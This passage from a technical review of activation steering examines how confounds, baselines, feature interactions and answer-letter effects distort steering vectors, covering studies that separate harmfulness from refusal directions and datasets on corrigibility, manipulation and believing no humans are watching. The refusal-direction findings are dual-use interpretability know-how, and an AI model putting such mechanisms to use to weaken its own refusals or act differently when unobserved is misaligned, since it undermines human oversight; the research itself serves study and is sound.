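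Xenos and colleagues ran this experiment to support their own method, and their way of finding topics favours it. They clustered activations, so the model was sure to represent every planted topic strongly. A subtler confound, such as politeness, might do less damage and be harder to remove. Their main comparison is with the grand-mean-centred vector, which is their own method without its last step. They also list the plain difference of means as a comparison method, but don't give its score on the skewed data in the main text or the appendices. Under the linear model, the difference of means would also keep the topic, unless the negative set had the same skew.

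Unwanted content is harder to establish in vectors built from ordinary data. Xenos and colleagues also passed some of their vectors through the model's final step, which converts an activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary. For "date-related programming" in the model Qwen3-8B, the top words for the plain difference of means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", none of which is obviously related to dates or code. For "surprise" in another model, the top words were "wow", "trembling" and "prelude", which fit the concept better. Xenos and colleagues chose these two vectors as illustrations and caution that such word lists don't measure how steering changes the output. The first list suggests that the vector contains something other than its concept, but it isn't enough to identify what that is or which imbalance put it there.

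### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal vectors usually come from two separate collections of requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a typical example, averages the last-token activations over 450 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and subtracts the average over 450 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of general tasks for training models. The resulting vector mixes at least three differences: the AdvBench requests are harmful, the model refuses most of them, and they differ from the Alpaca requests in subject, phrasing and length. These differences nearly always occur together, so few requests can be used to separate them.

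*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. To separate harmfulness from refusal, the study included harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, as well as harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. The harmless requests that it refused often contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

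They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that a chat model's template adds after every request. At each position, they averaged the activations for each of the two ordinary groups and checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to answered harmless ones. At the last token of the template, both kinds were instead closer to requests that had received the same response. This reversal appeared in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in the later layers of Llama 2. The same two sets of requests can therefore give a vector that mostly reflects harmfulness or one that mostly reflects refusal, depending on which of these two nearby tokens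 the researcher reads.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the activations for new requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered.

A low cosine is weak evidence on its own that the two directions represent different things. They come from different tokens, and Braun's vectors for a single behaviour could be just as far apart.

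In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of adding the harmfulness and refusal directions. They appended a question to each request that asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the model's answer changed from "No" to "Certainly", as it would for a harmful request. If the direction merely triggered refusals, the answer should have stayed "No", which is also a word that models use to refuse. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Both directions can make a model refuse a harmless request when no question is appended, so counting refusals alone would not have revealed this difference.

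This matters for anyone who averages over harmful and harmless requests. Suppose that the refusal direction $r$ and the harmfulness direction $h$ both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, and that the vector contains both in full. Its cosine with either one is then

$$\frac{(r+h)\cdot r}{\|r+h\|}=\frac{1+0.1}{\sqrt{2+2\times0.1}}\approx0.74$$

This vector bears an equally strong resemblance to a known refusal direction and to harmfulness, so a researcher who compared it only with the refusal direction might wrongly conclude that she had isolated refusal.

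Later studies have found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions differ most in the late layers, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, and finds the same structure across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The change that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction at every layer. The signal that separated harmful from harmless requests was strongest at layer 9, while the refusal change kept growing in length, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

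The causal evidence is less consistent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It also repeated the appended-question test on two other models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with a random direction of the same length. The paper therefore bases its causal claim on the Qwen result. It also compared what refusal depends on in four models. Refusal clearly depended on harmfulness in only two of them. In a third, it depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was indeterminate.

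Some of the apparent separation between the two directions may also come from the exceptions, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that harmless requests refused for their alarming words lowered the cosine and so exaggerated the separation, and that refusal mainly followed harm once the researchers varied harm and wording separately. Whatever makes a model refuse a harmless request can itself become a confound.

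The exceptions don't always fall where Zhao and colleagues found them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed a difference of means between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then placed other requests along it. At layer 11, harmless requests that the model refused overlapped with those it answered, so the vector there separated requests by something closer to harmfulness than to refusal, although it was meant to capture refusal. The choice of layer may explain the disagreement, since the refusal pattern appeared at different depths in Zhao and colleagues' three models.

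None of these results separates harmfulness from the other differences between datasets such as AdvBench and Alpaca. A direction that changes a model's answer about harm must contain something related to harm, but it may also contain the phrasing typical of harmful-request datasets.

### Corrigibility vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also tried to list a vector's contents directly. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this for corrigibility, using 290 of Panickssery and colleagues' question pairs and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Because all the questions are about changes to how a language model behaves, they suspect that the vector may include features related to computer science and language modelling, but they don't test this.

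This confound is less likely than it sounds, because both answers in a pair share a question, so the question's topic cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Computing-related content could remain in the vector only if the choice of answer changed how the model represents the topic.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features seem to match recognisable concepts, so the list of active features can roughly describe what an activation contains.

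If computing-related features appeared in the list for the corrigibility vector, that would seem to confirm the suspicion. But Mayne and colleagues found that the list mostly describes the autoencoder. It computes the strength of each feature as

$$f(a)=\sigma(Wa+b)$$

where $Wa$ measures how well the activation $a$ matches each feature, $b$ is a fixed bias for each feature, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. A steering vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so $Wa$ is small and the bias largely determines the result.

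One check was to decompose a vector of zeros, which contains nothing. The two strongest features in the result had strengths of 89.1 and 35.9. The same two features were also the strongest for the corrigibility vector, at 95.0 and 36.3, and for the vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. A researcher who looked at only one behaviour's features might have wrongly concluded that these two were related to that behaviour.

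Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction that produces the vector removes an offset that ordinary activations share. For the top feature, this offset points strongly away from the feature's direction, and the autoencoder has learned a bias of 86.2 to compensate, so the feature normally stays near zero. Without the offset, the bias makes the feature appear to be active whatever the vector's length.

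The second problem is that a sparse autoencoder can't represent a negative amount of a feature, while a difference between two averages can contain one. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. The vector should contain negative amounts of these features, but the autoencoder sets them to zero. It can also activate a different feature in their place. One feature was strong on the negative prompts and absent from the positive ones, so the vector pointed away from it. Another feature, rarely active on either kind of prompt, pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the first (cosine −0.82), so it appeared in the list as if the vector promoted it.

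This makes earlier reports of irrelevant features in steering vectors hard to interpret. Mayne and colleagues cite work on GPT-2-XL in which removing features that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved steering. The researchers may have removed a real confound, but some of those features may have come from the autoencoder's bias.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. The autoencoder then receives ordinary activations as input, and the differences can be negative. Kaneko and colleagues used this order for their sentiment vectors. It requires two decompositions for each pair, so the autoencoder's errors can accumulate. Until someone tests the corrigibility vector this way, the claim that it contains computing-related content remains a guess.

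### Vectors that depend on the baseline words

The content of a vector that represents a single word depends on which other words the researcher subtracts. Researchers use such vectors to test whether a model can report a concept inserted into its activations. To make one, they typically ask the model about the word, record the activation just before it replies, and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words.

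If $a_w$ is the activation for word $w$, and $\bar a_X$ and $\bar a_Y$ are the averages over two baseline lists, the two possible vectors are $a_w-\bar a_X$ and $a_w-\bar a_Y$. They differ by

$$(a_w-\bar a_X)-(a_w-\bar a_Y)=\bar a_Y-\bar a_X$$

The word $w$ has dropped out. Changing the list therefore shifts the vector for every word by the same amount in the same direction.

Suppose the activation for "apple" has three orthogonal components: one of length 2 for being a physical object, one of length 2 for being a fruit, and one of length 1 for what is specific to apples. Suppose also that what is specific to each baseline word averages out. If the baseline words are other fruits, only the apple-specific component remains in the vector. If they are household objects, the fruit component remains too, and the vector's cosine with the apple-specific component is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. If they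 are abstract nouns such as "justice", all three components remain and the cosine falls to 0.33.

It isn't obvious which of these vectors is right. A researcher who wants the model to talk about apples and not pears would call the fruit component a confound, but one who wants everything the model associates with apples would not. The baseline partly defines the concept here, whereas with a refusal vector the behaviour of interest is at least clear in principle.

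A longer list makes the baseline more stable, but the vector still depends on which words are on the list. A thousand abstract nouns and a thousand household objects would give two stable baselines but different vectors. If a model reports noticing apples after a researcher adds one of these vectors, she can repeat the experiment with another list to see whether the report depends on her choice of words.

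On AxBench, the choice of baseline clearly affected steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, Xenos and colleagues' full method scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the plain difference of means, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.19 higher than the grand-mean-centred vector, which omits the method's last step. Replacing the baseline alone therefore raised the score by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. We can't tell from this improvement what the old baseline had left in the vector.

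Adding five to ten other concepts to the baseline brought most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with twenty, and it declined with fifty. The added concepts also changed which directions the method removed, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the baseline.

### Emotion vectors from an uneven corpus

When a dataset has several categories, the baseline also depends on how much weight each category gets. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from 53,994 labelled Reddit comments. Of these, 19,440 expressed joy and 17,716 were neutral, but only 881 expressed disgust and 814 fear. They did not reweight the categories, and they say that the vectors "may partly reflect corpus priors", meaning the frequencies in the data.

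Whether uneven category sizes skew the vectors depends on the order of averaging. The paper's formula averages the activations within each category, then subtracts the unweighted average of the other six category averages from the target category's average. Each of the six counts equally, however many comments it contains, so the uneven sizes don't create an imbalance, though the small categories make the vectors noisier.

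Pooling all the other comments before averaging would give a different vector. Suppose anger, disgust, fear and sadness share a direction for unpleasantness, which joy, surprise and neutral comments lack. Three of the six categories that the formula subtracts from anger are unpleasant, so the imbalance in unpleasantness is $1-3/6=0.5$. Only 5,317 of the 48,312 other comments are unpleasant, so pooling them would raise the imbalance to 0.89. Joy and neutral comments would dominate the baseline, and the anger vector would contain more general unpleasantness.

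Even at 0.5, steering towards anger should make a text more unpleasant in general. This fits the results of Diallo and colleagues, who steered a version of Llama 3 and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, each text being scored for all six emotions. As the strength of the anger vector increased, readers saw more anger, disgust and sadness, and slightly more fear. Steering towards disgust also raised the ratings for anger, and steering towards fear raised those for sadness.

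Diallo and colleagues attribute this overlap to the way people perceive emotions, since an angry text often sounds disgusted too. They point out that an automatic classifier mostly detected only the intended emotion. However, the classifier's scores must sum to 1, so a high score for one emotion forces the others down, and the classifier is a poor test for several emotions at once. Even so, it showed the overlap for anger, where its anger score rose from about 0.05 to 0.2 while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5.

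The number of comments for each emotion doesn't explain which emotions were easy to steer. Fear had the fewest comments and one of the strongest effects, while surprise had seven times as many and barely responded to steering. A researcher could test whether the baseline causes the overlap by computing the anger vector against only disgust, fear and sadness. Unpleasantness would then be equally common on both sides and would cancel out. If readers still saw more disgust in the steered texts, general unpleasantness in the vector could not be the reason.

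## Why does one vector help on some inputs and reverse the behaviour on others?

A steering vector without confounds can still push the behaviour the wrong way on half of its inputs. This happens when features interact, meaning that the activation change associated with the behaviour depends on something else in the input. In multiple-choice tests of some behaviours, the vector makes the behaviour less likely on almost half of the questions. The letters and words that label the answers account for part of this, but much of it still has no agreed explanation.

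### Two directions, one average

The linear model assumed that the behaviour always moves the activation by the same $v$. Suppose instead that it moves the activation by $v+w$ on half of the inputs and by $v-w$ on the other half. If $g$ is $+1$ for the first half and $-1$ for the second, the activation is

$$a=c+b\,(v+g\,w)+\varepsilon$$

When the two halves are equally common in the training data, $g$ averages to zero, so the $w$ term vanishes and the difference of means is $v$ plus noise.

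What happens when a researcher adds $v$ depends on how the later layers turn an activation into behaviour. Suppose they respond along the local direction, so that adding a vector $s$ changes the behaviour by $s\cdot(v+g\,w)$. Adding $v$ then changes it by

$$v\cdot(v\pm w)=\|v\|^2\pm v\cdot w$$

Let $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(1.5,1)$. The two local directions are $v+w=(2.5,1)$ and $v-w=(-0.5,-1)$. Adding $v$ changes the behaviour by $+2.5$ on the first half of the inputs and by $-0.5$ on the second half, which is $+1$ on average. Balancing $g$ has removed $w$ from the vector, but the vector still reverses the behaviour on half of the inputs.

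A researcher who measures only the average effect would call this vector a success. Under these assumptions, the average can't even be negative. If the local directions are $d_i$ and each applies to a share $p_i$ of the inputs, the steering vector is $s=\sum_i p_i d_i$ and its average effect is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(s\cdot d_i)=s\cdot s=\|s\|^2$$

So a positive average on questions like those in the training data says little about how many inputs the vector helps.

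Only the part of $w$ that lies along $v$ causes reversals. With $w=(0,10)$, the two local directions would be nearly opposite, yet adding $v$ would still change the behaviour by $+1$ on every input. When two directions are equally common, a reversal can occur only if one is longer than the other, and only on inputs with the shorter direction. In the example, the lengths are about 2.7 and 1.1.

Oddly, an unbalanced training set can do better here. If only 30% of the training inputs come from the first half, the average is

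$$0.3\,(2.5,1)+0.7\,(-0.5,-1)=(0.4,-0.4)$$

Adding this vector changes the behaviour by $+0.6$ on the first half and $+0.2$ on the second. Unless the two directions are exact opposites, some fixed vector works on both halves, but the balanced average might not. To find one that does, the researcher would need to know that $g$ matters.

This explanation assumes that the later layers respond along the local direction. If they responded along $v$ on every input, adding $v$ would have the same effect on all of them, and $w$ would be harmless variation. Finding two directions in a model's activations therefore doesn't prove that steering will reverse the behaviour. Testing that requires steering the model and checking the effect on each input.

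### Truth under negation

The best-known pair of directions concerns whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements to tell true from false using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) showed that a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic could also tell true from false for both kinds of statement on other topics. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones.

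Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation that has the same form as the interaction above. They collected statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and negated each by inserting "not". They ran these through Llama 3 8B and recorded the activation at the last token at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They then fitted

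$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau\,p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the set of statements, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The difference between true and false is $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. So $2t_G$ plays the part of $v$, and $2t_P$ the part of $w$.

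To test the fit, Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time and measured how often a random true statement on that topic scored higher than a random false one. Along $t_G$, the true statement nearly always scored higher, for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it nearly always scored higher for affirmative statements but almost never for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and $t_G$ also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

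This explains the earlier failure. A direction learned from affirmative statements is a mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$. If it is roughly $t_G+t_P$, the gap between true and false negated statements along it is proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2$$

This is zero if the two parts are equally long. In the experiment, true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction. A balanced set of affirmative and negated statements recovers $t_G$, which ranks both kinds correctly, so truth is a case where the shared direction works for both halves. (The experiment classified statements and did not steer the model, so it doesn't show what adding $t_G$ would do.)

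The same data also fit a single truth direction plus a confound. The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for "The city of Bhopal is in India", which is true, and for "The city of Bhopal is not in India", which is false. Both sentences pair a city with its own country, and perhaps $t_P$ represents that match. Among affirmative statements, every true one has the match and no false one does, so overlap fails and the match stays in the vector. Negated statements supply the missing exceptions, such as the second Bhopal sentence, which is false but has the match. An interaction with one feature (here, polarity) can therefore be the same thing as a confound with another (the match), and the activations alone aren't enough to determine which description is right.

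Later work has mostly built on this result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from the two-dimensional picture and studies 14 models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies difficulty instead of negation by varying how many steps a model needs to decide whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and finds that they are not exact opposites, so truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis either. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions how general the failure on negation is, and hypothesises that it depends more on the model than on the kind of classifier.

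### Reversals on ordinary questions

Tan and colleagues found that steering can reverse the behaviour even on ordinary questions, without negation or other unusual features. They computed CAA vectors for 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets have about 1,000 questions each and come from a collection that a language model wrote to probe other models' personalities, opinions and attitudes to risk. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing.

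One dataset, for example, tests whether a model prefers small immediate rewards to large delayed ones. A typical question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The positive answer is the immediate reward, which is option A in some questions and option B in others.

For every test question, the vector was added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and the logit difference (the positive answer's raw score minus the other answer's) was recorded each time. The question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven points. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of strength raises the difference by 2. If the slope is negative, the vector makes the intended behaviour less likely, and the question is called an anti-steerable input.

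Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including some below zero. In datasets where steering worked well overall, such as the one on a model's willingness to accept a neutral change to its goals, most questions clustered around the middle of the range. The slopes more often formed two clusters in datasets where steering worked badly, such as the one on preference for immediate rewards. In some datasets, one cluster lay below zero and almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

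The interaction would produce two clusters of steering effects, one for inputs where the behaviour's direction is $v+w$ and one for inputs where it is $v-w$. A single broad cluster centred on zero would also make half of the inputs anti-steerable, but it would suggest that the vector had little to do with the behaviour. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the shape of the distribution, not just the share of reversed inputs.

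Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets with the lowest steerability and found the same layer for almost all of them, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the poor results. Datasets that steered well in one of the two models tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Variation in steerability between questions was less consistent across the two models, with a correlation of 0.47.

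### Why this is not just a preference for a letter

Tan and colleagues found that the answer labels helped predict which questions would reverse the vector's effect. In many datasets, the vector worked better when the positive answer was A than when it was B, or vice versa. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" as answers, it also mattered which of the two was positive. These differences explained much of the variation in some datasets but left much of it unexplained in many others.

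Language models are known to favour certain letters in multiple-choice tests, which changes how likely they are to choose a letter before any steering. Tan and colleagues found a different effect, which they call steerability bias, where the letter changes how much the model responds to steering. The table illustrates both with made-up numbers. In the first two rows, the model favours A by 2 before steering. In the last two, it has no preference before steering, but the vector works on one letter and has the opposite effect on the other.

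| Case | Logit difference at strength −1 | At 0 | At 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference for A, positive answer is A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain preference for A, positive answer is B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Steerability bias, positive answer is A | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Steerability bias, positive answer is B | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average steerability is 1 in both cases. A researcher can correct a plain preference by subtracting the head start from the scores. This doesn't correct steerability bias, because the subtraction shifts the line without changing its slope.

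Balancing the training data doesn't remove steerability bias, since Tan and colleagues found it in data with balanced labels. The activation difference is $v+w$ when the positive answer is A and $v-w$ when it is B, where $v$ is the behaviour and $w$ is the difference between the letters. Averaging over balanced data removes $w$, but the remaining $v$ may not be orthogonal to $w$. If $v$ has a component that favours A, steering will push towards A on every question, whichever answer A stands for.

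The favoured letter also differed between behaviours. Vectors for accepting a neutral change of goal worked better when the positive answer was B, while vectors for a dataset about self-awareness worked better when it was A. A fixed quirk in how the model handles letters would have favoured the same letter for both.

Steering tended to work better when "Yes" was the positive answer, but the results for "Yes" and "No" are harder to interpret. Many of these questions present a statement and ask whether the model would say it, so the positive answer depends on whether the statement expresses the behaviour or its opposite. For example, one statement in a dataset on manipulating people reads "I will clearly communicate my true motives and intentions", so the answer that shows manipulation is "No". The apparent bias towards a word could therefore be a difference between endorsing a bad statement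 and rejecting a good one, which a model may well represent differently.

### How many inputs reverse?

Braun later counted reversals on his 36 datasets, which come from the same collection. His measure was slightly different: a question was anti-steerable if adding the vector once, at strength 1, lowered the logit difference. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

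Changing the type of prompt used to compute the vector made little difference to the overall share of anti-steerable questions, which ranged from 29% to 43% across the seven types. On the six most steerable datasets, the share ranged from 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and vectors from some prompt types lowered even the average logit difference.

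These shares indicate how large the average effect is compared with the variation between questions. If the effects in a dataset followed a bell curve, a third of them would fall below zero when the average was 0.43 standard deviations above zero, 3% when it was 1.9 standard deviations above, and half when it was zero. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also be expected to lower the logit difference on about half of the questions, so the worst datasets in Braun's results look no better than chance by this count.

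How well steering works overall depends largely on the dataset, but which questions reverse also depends on the vector. Datasets that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, but this relation was much weaker across individual questions. For some pairs of prompt types it was negative, meaning that the questions one vector steered well tended to be ones the other steered badly. This counts against the idea that certain questions resist steering whatever the vector.

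### What happens when the answers get new letters?

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied vectors from data that, unlike the datasets above, doesn't balance the letters. Their main source was NormBank, a collection of everyday situations labelled as taboo, normal or expected. The label depends on the details. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They paired situations that shared a setting and a behaviour but had different labels, and asked four open models with seven to nine billion parameters to classify them.

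When the researchers computed the vectors, option A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Every example labelled "expected" therefore had C as its correct answer, so the label's meaning was confounded with its letter. The prompts did not include the answer, but the researchers recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, after the list of options, when the model was about to choose a letter.

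They then kept each vector fixed and gave the options new letters. Suppose a vector should push answers from "taboo" towards "expected", and A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector will raise the score of A if it encodes the meaning, but C if it encodes the letter, because C used to stand for expected. Since any push of this size might change the scores, they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

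Under the original lettering, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer by 4.63 relative to the answer it steered away from, which multiplies the odds by about 100. Under the five other letterings, the effect on the original letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13. The effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and was negative for two letterings and almost exactly zero for a third. So the same vector could promote or oppose a judgement, depending on which letter stood for it.

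In further tests, the effect depended more on an option's letter than on its line. It also carried over to other symbols in the same order, though more weakly. A vector that had favoured C favoured Z when the options were X, Y and Z, and 3 when they were 1, 2 and 3. In Mistral 7B, the effect fell from 4.7 with A, B and C to about 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers.

Gao and colleagues next built balanced vectors by computing a vector under each of the six possible letterings, averaging the six and scaling the result to the length of the ordinary vector. The table shows the effect on the original letters minus the effect on the intended meaning, averaged over many combinations of lettering, symbols and option order. A positive number means the vector had a larger effect on the letters than on the meaning.

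| Model | Ordinary vector | Balanced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| All four | 0.58 | −0.96 |

Balancing made steering depend more on the answer's meaning in every model, though in Mistral the letter still had slightly more influence. Under the original lettering, the gain from steering fell from 4.62 to 1.26. When the model had to answer in words instead of letters, the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Testing only the original format would have made the balanced vector look much worse.

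The length lost in averaging roughly indicates how much of each vector depended on the lettering. Before rescaling, the average of the six vectors was about 75% as long as a typical one. If the six are equally long, the shared part makes up $0.75^2\approx0.56$ of the squared length, and the other 44% changes with the lettering.

Steering with a part of the ordinary vector that contained only 15% of its squared length kept 96% of the letter effect. This part lay in the few directions in which each model's activation most strongly influenced its choice between letters. A random vector of the same length in the same directions had a much weaker effect. The rest of the ordinary vector had almost no effect on the letters and little on the meaning.

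The results differ between models and tasks. In Qwen, even the ordinary vector mostly followed the meaning. It also did so when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the vectors in the other three models again followed the letter. On a third dataset, which asks whether an action is bad, OK or good, vectors followed the meaning under all five new letterings when the results were averaged over the models. However, for three of the four models, the researchers took these vectors from a layer about halfway through the model instead of three quarters of the way through. On NormBank, the letter also had no advantage at the halfway point and gained one only in later layers, so the layer's depth may explain the exception better than the dataset does.

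Gao and colleagues also tested whether steering helped the model tell apart the two situations in each NormBank pair, which deserve different labels. Neither ordinary nor balanced vectors did better than random ones. A balanced vector makes the model more likely to give an answer that means "expected", but it does so for the engineer as well as the chef.

Reversals on letter-based multiple-choice tests don't always carry over to ordinary text. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated the written answers from 0 to 10, and a sample of the ratings was checked against human scores. The refusal vector shifted the models strongly towards the refusing option in the multiple-choice test but did not increase refusals in writing. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score of the sycophantic option but raised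 sycophancy in the written answers by about 1.1 points. Tan and colleagues and Braun counted reversals only in multiple-choice tests, so an input that counts as anti-steerable there may respond quite differently in a conversation.

### Which explanation fits?

A confound in the steering vector $s$ is the simplest candidate explanation, but it can produce this pattern only if its relation to the behaviour changes from one input to the next. If the model responds along the same direction $r$ on every input, adding $s$ changes the behaviour by $r\cdot s$ on all of them, however many confounds $s$ contains. That change may be too small or have the wrong sign, but it can't help on some inputs and hurt on others.

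Answer letters meet this condition because a vector that makes the model more likely to answer C helps when C stands for the target answer and hurts when it stands for the opposite one. Confounding therefore explains much of what happened on NormBank, where balancing the letters reduced the problem, as expected. It is a weaker explanation for the results of Tan and colleagues, who balanced the letters from the start. Some other feature could still have been unbalanced in their data, but that feature would also need to help on some questions and hurt on others.

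The behaviour may instead have several directions. Tan and colleagues suggest that a dataset may group together behaviours that the model treats as separate. For instance, agreeing with a manipulative statement and rejecting an honest one both count as manipulation in the data. This would account for the two clusters of steerability. Truth under negation shows that models can have such pairs of directions. Several directions would also explain why the reversals remain after the answers are balanced, since the balanced average is just $v$.

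The last possibility is that the behaviour has no linear direction. In the extreme case, $v$ is zero. Examples of the behaviour then lie at $w$ and $-w$, on either side of the examples without it, and the two averages coincide. The computed vector is therefore pure noise and would reverse the behaviour on about half of the inputs. Braun favours this kind of explanation. He found that steering was less reliable where the individual activation differences disagreed in direction and the positive and negative activations overlapped, and he takes this as a sign that a linear direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

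However, several directions would also produce low agreement between the differences. In the example with $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(1.5,1)$, the two kinds of difference have cosine similarities of 0.93 and −0.45 with their mean, an average of only 0.24, even though the behaviour is perfectly linear within each half. Low agreement therefore shows that one vector is not enough, but not whether two would be.

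These last two explanations differ partly in degree. As Tan and colleagues point out, any continuous response looks linear if the steps are small enough, so each input probably has some direction that promotes the behaviour. The difference depends on how many inputs can share a direction. If two or three vectors cover nearly all inputs, the behaviour has several directions, but if nearly every input needs its own vector, a fixed one is unsuitable.

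A researcher could test this by splitting the training questions on a feature she suspects matters, such as whether the statement expresses the behaviour or its opposite, and computing a vector for each group. Each group would need enough pairs to give a stable vector. If each vector worked on new questions from its own group and rarely reversed the behaviour, the behaviour would have several directions. If each vector still reversed the behaviour on a third of those questions, she would have to try another split or stop looking for a linear direction. Tan and colleagues propose, as future work, a method that would find the separate behaviours without a researcher having to choose the feature to split on.

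## Does the vector still work when the prompts change?

A vector that steers well on its original prompts usually keeps some of its effect when the prompts change, but how much depends on the change. Adding a sentence of instructions mostly preserves the ranking of datasets by how well steering works on them, and vectors for simple word tasks lose little of their effect when the prompts are reworded. Sycophancy vectors lose about half of their effect on a new subject, and some vectors that work in multiple-choice tests have little effect on free-text answers. Confounds can cause such failures, but so can interactions and damage to the model's output.

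### Why a confound can help at first and fail later

Suppose a researcher builds a vector for risk-taking from questions such as "Would you bet your savings on a coin toss?", and "Yes" is always the risky answer. Her vector is $s=v+u$, where $v$ is risk-taking and $u$ is the difference between "Yes" and "No". If the later layers respond along a direction $r$, adding the vector changes the behaviour by

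$$r\cdot s=r\cdot v+r\cdot u$$

Suppose $r\cdot v$ is always 1. On the original questions, $u$ adds another 2, so the vector looks three times as strong as a clean one. If she asks for a story about a casino, "Yes" is no longer a possible answer, so $u$ adds nothing and the total is 1. If she asks "Would you keep your savings in the bank?", the risky answer is "No", so $u$ subtracts 2 and the total is −1. A test on more questions of the original kind would favour the confounded vector over the clean one.

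A failure on new prompts doesn't prove that the vector had a confound. The behaviour may have a different direction in the new prompts, as truth seems to have in negated statements. The vector may also be so strong that it disrupts whatever the model writes.

### An extra sentence of instructions

Tan and colleagues wrote two sentences for each of their 40 datasets, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it. For the belief that no humans are watching, the encouraging sentence is "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put the sentence either in the system prompt, in place of the usual one about being helpful and honest, or at the start of the user's message. (The sentences for one dataset, on whether AI threatens humanity, look swapped in the paper's list. This matters little because both kinds were tested.)

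They tested four changes to the prompts. In two, they used a vector from the ordinary prompts to steer the model on questions with an encouraging or a discouraging user message. In the other two, the vector came from prompts with an encouraging system prompt and the test questions had a discouraging user message, or the reverse. They scaled the vectors to the same length so that a longer one had no advantage.

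| Rank correlation between | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability on original and on changed prompts | 0.891 | 0.694 |
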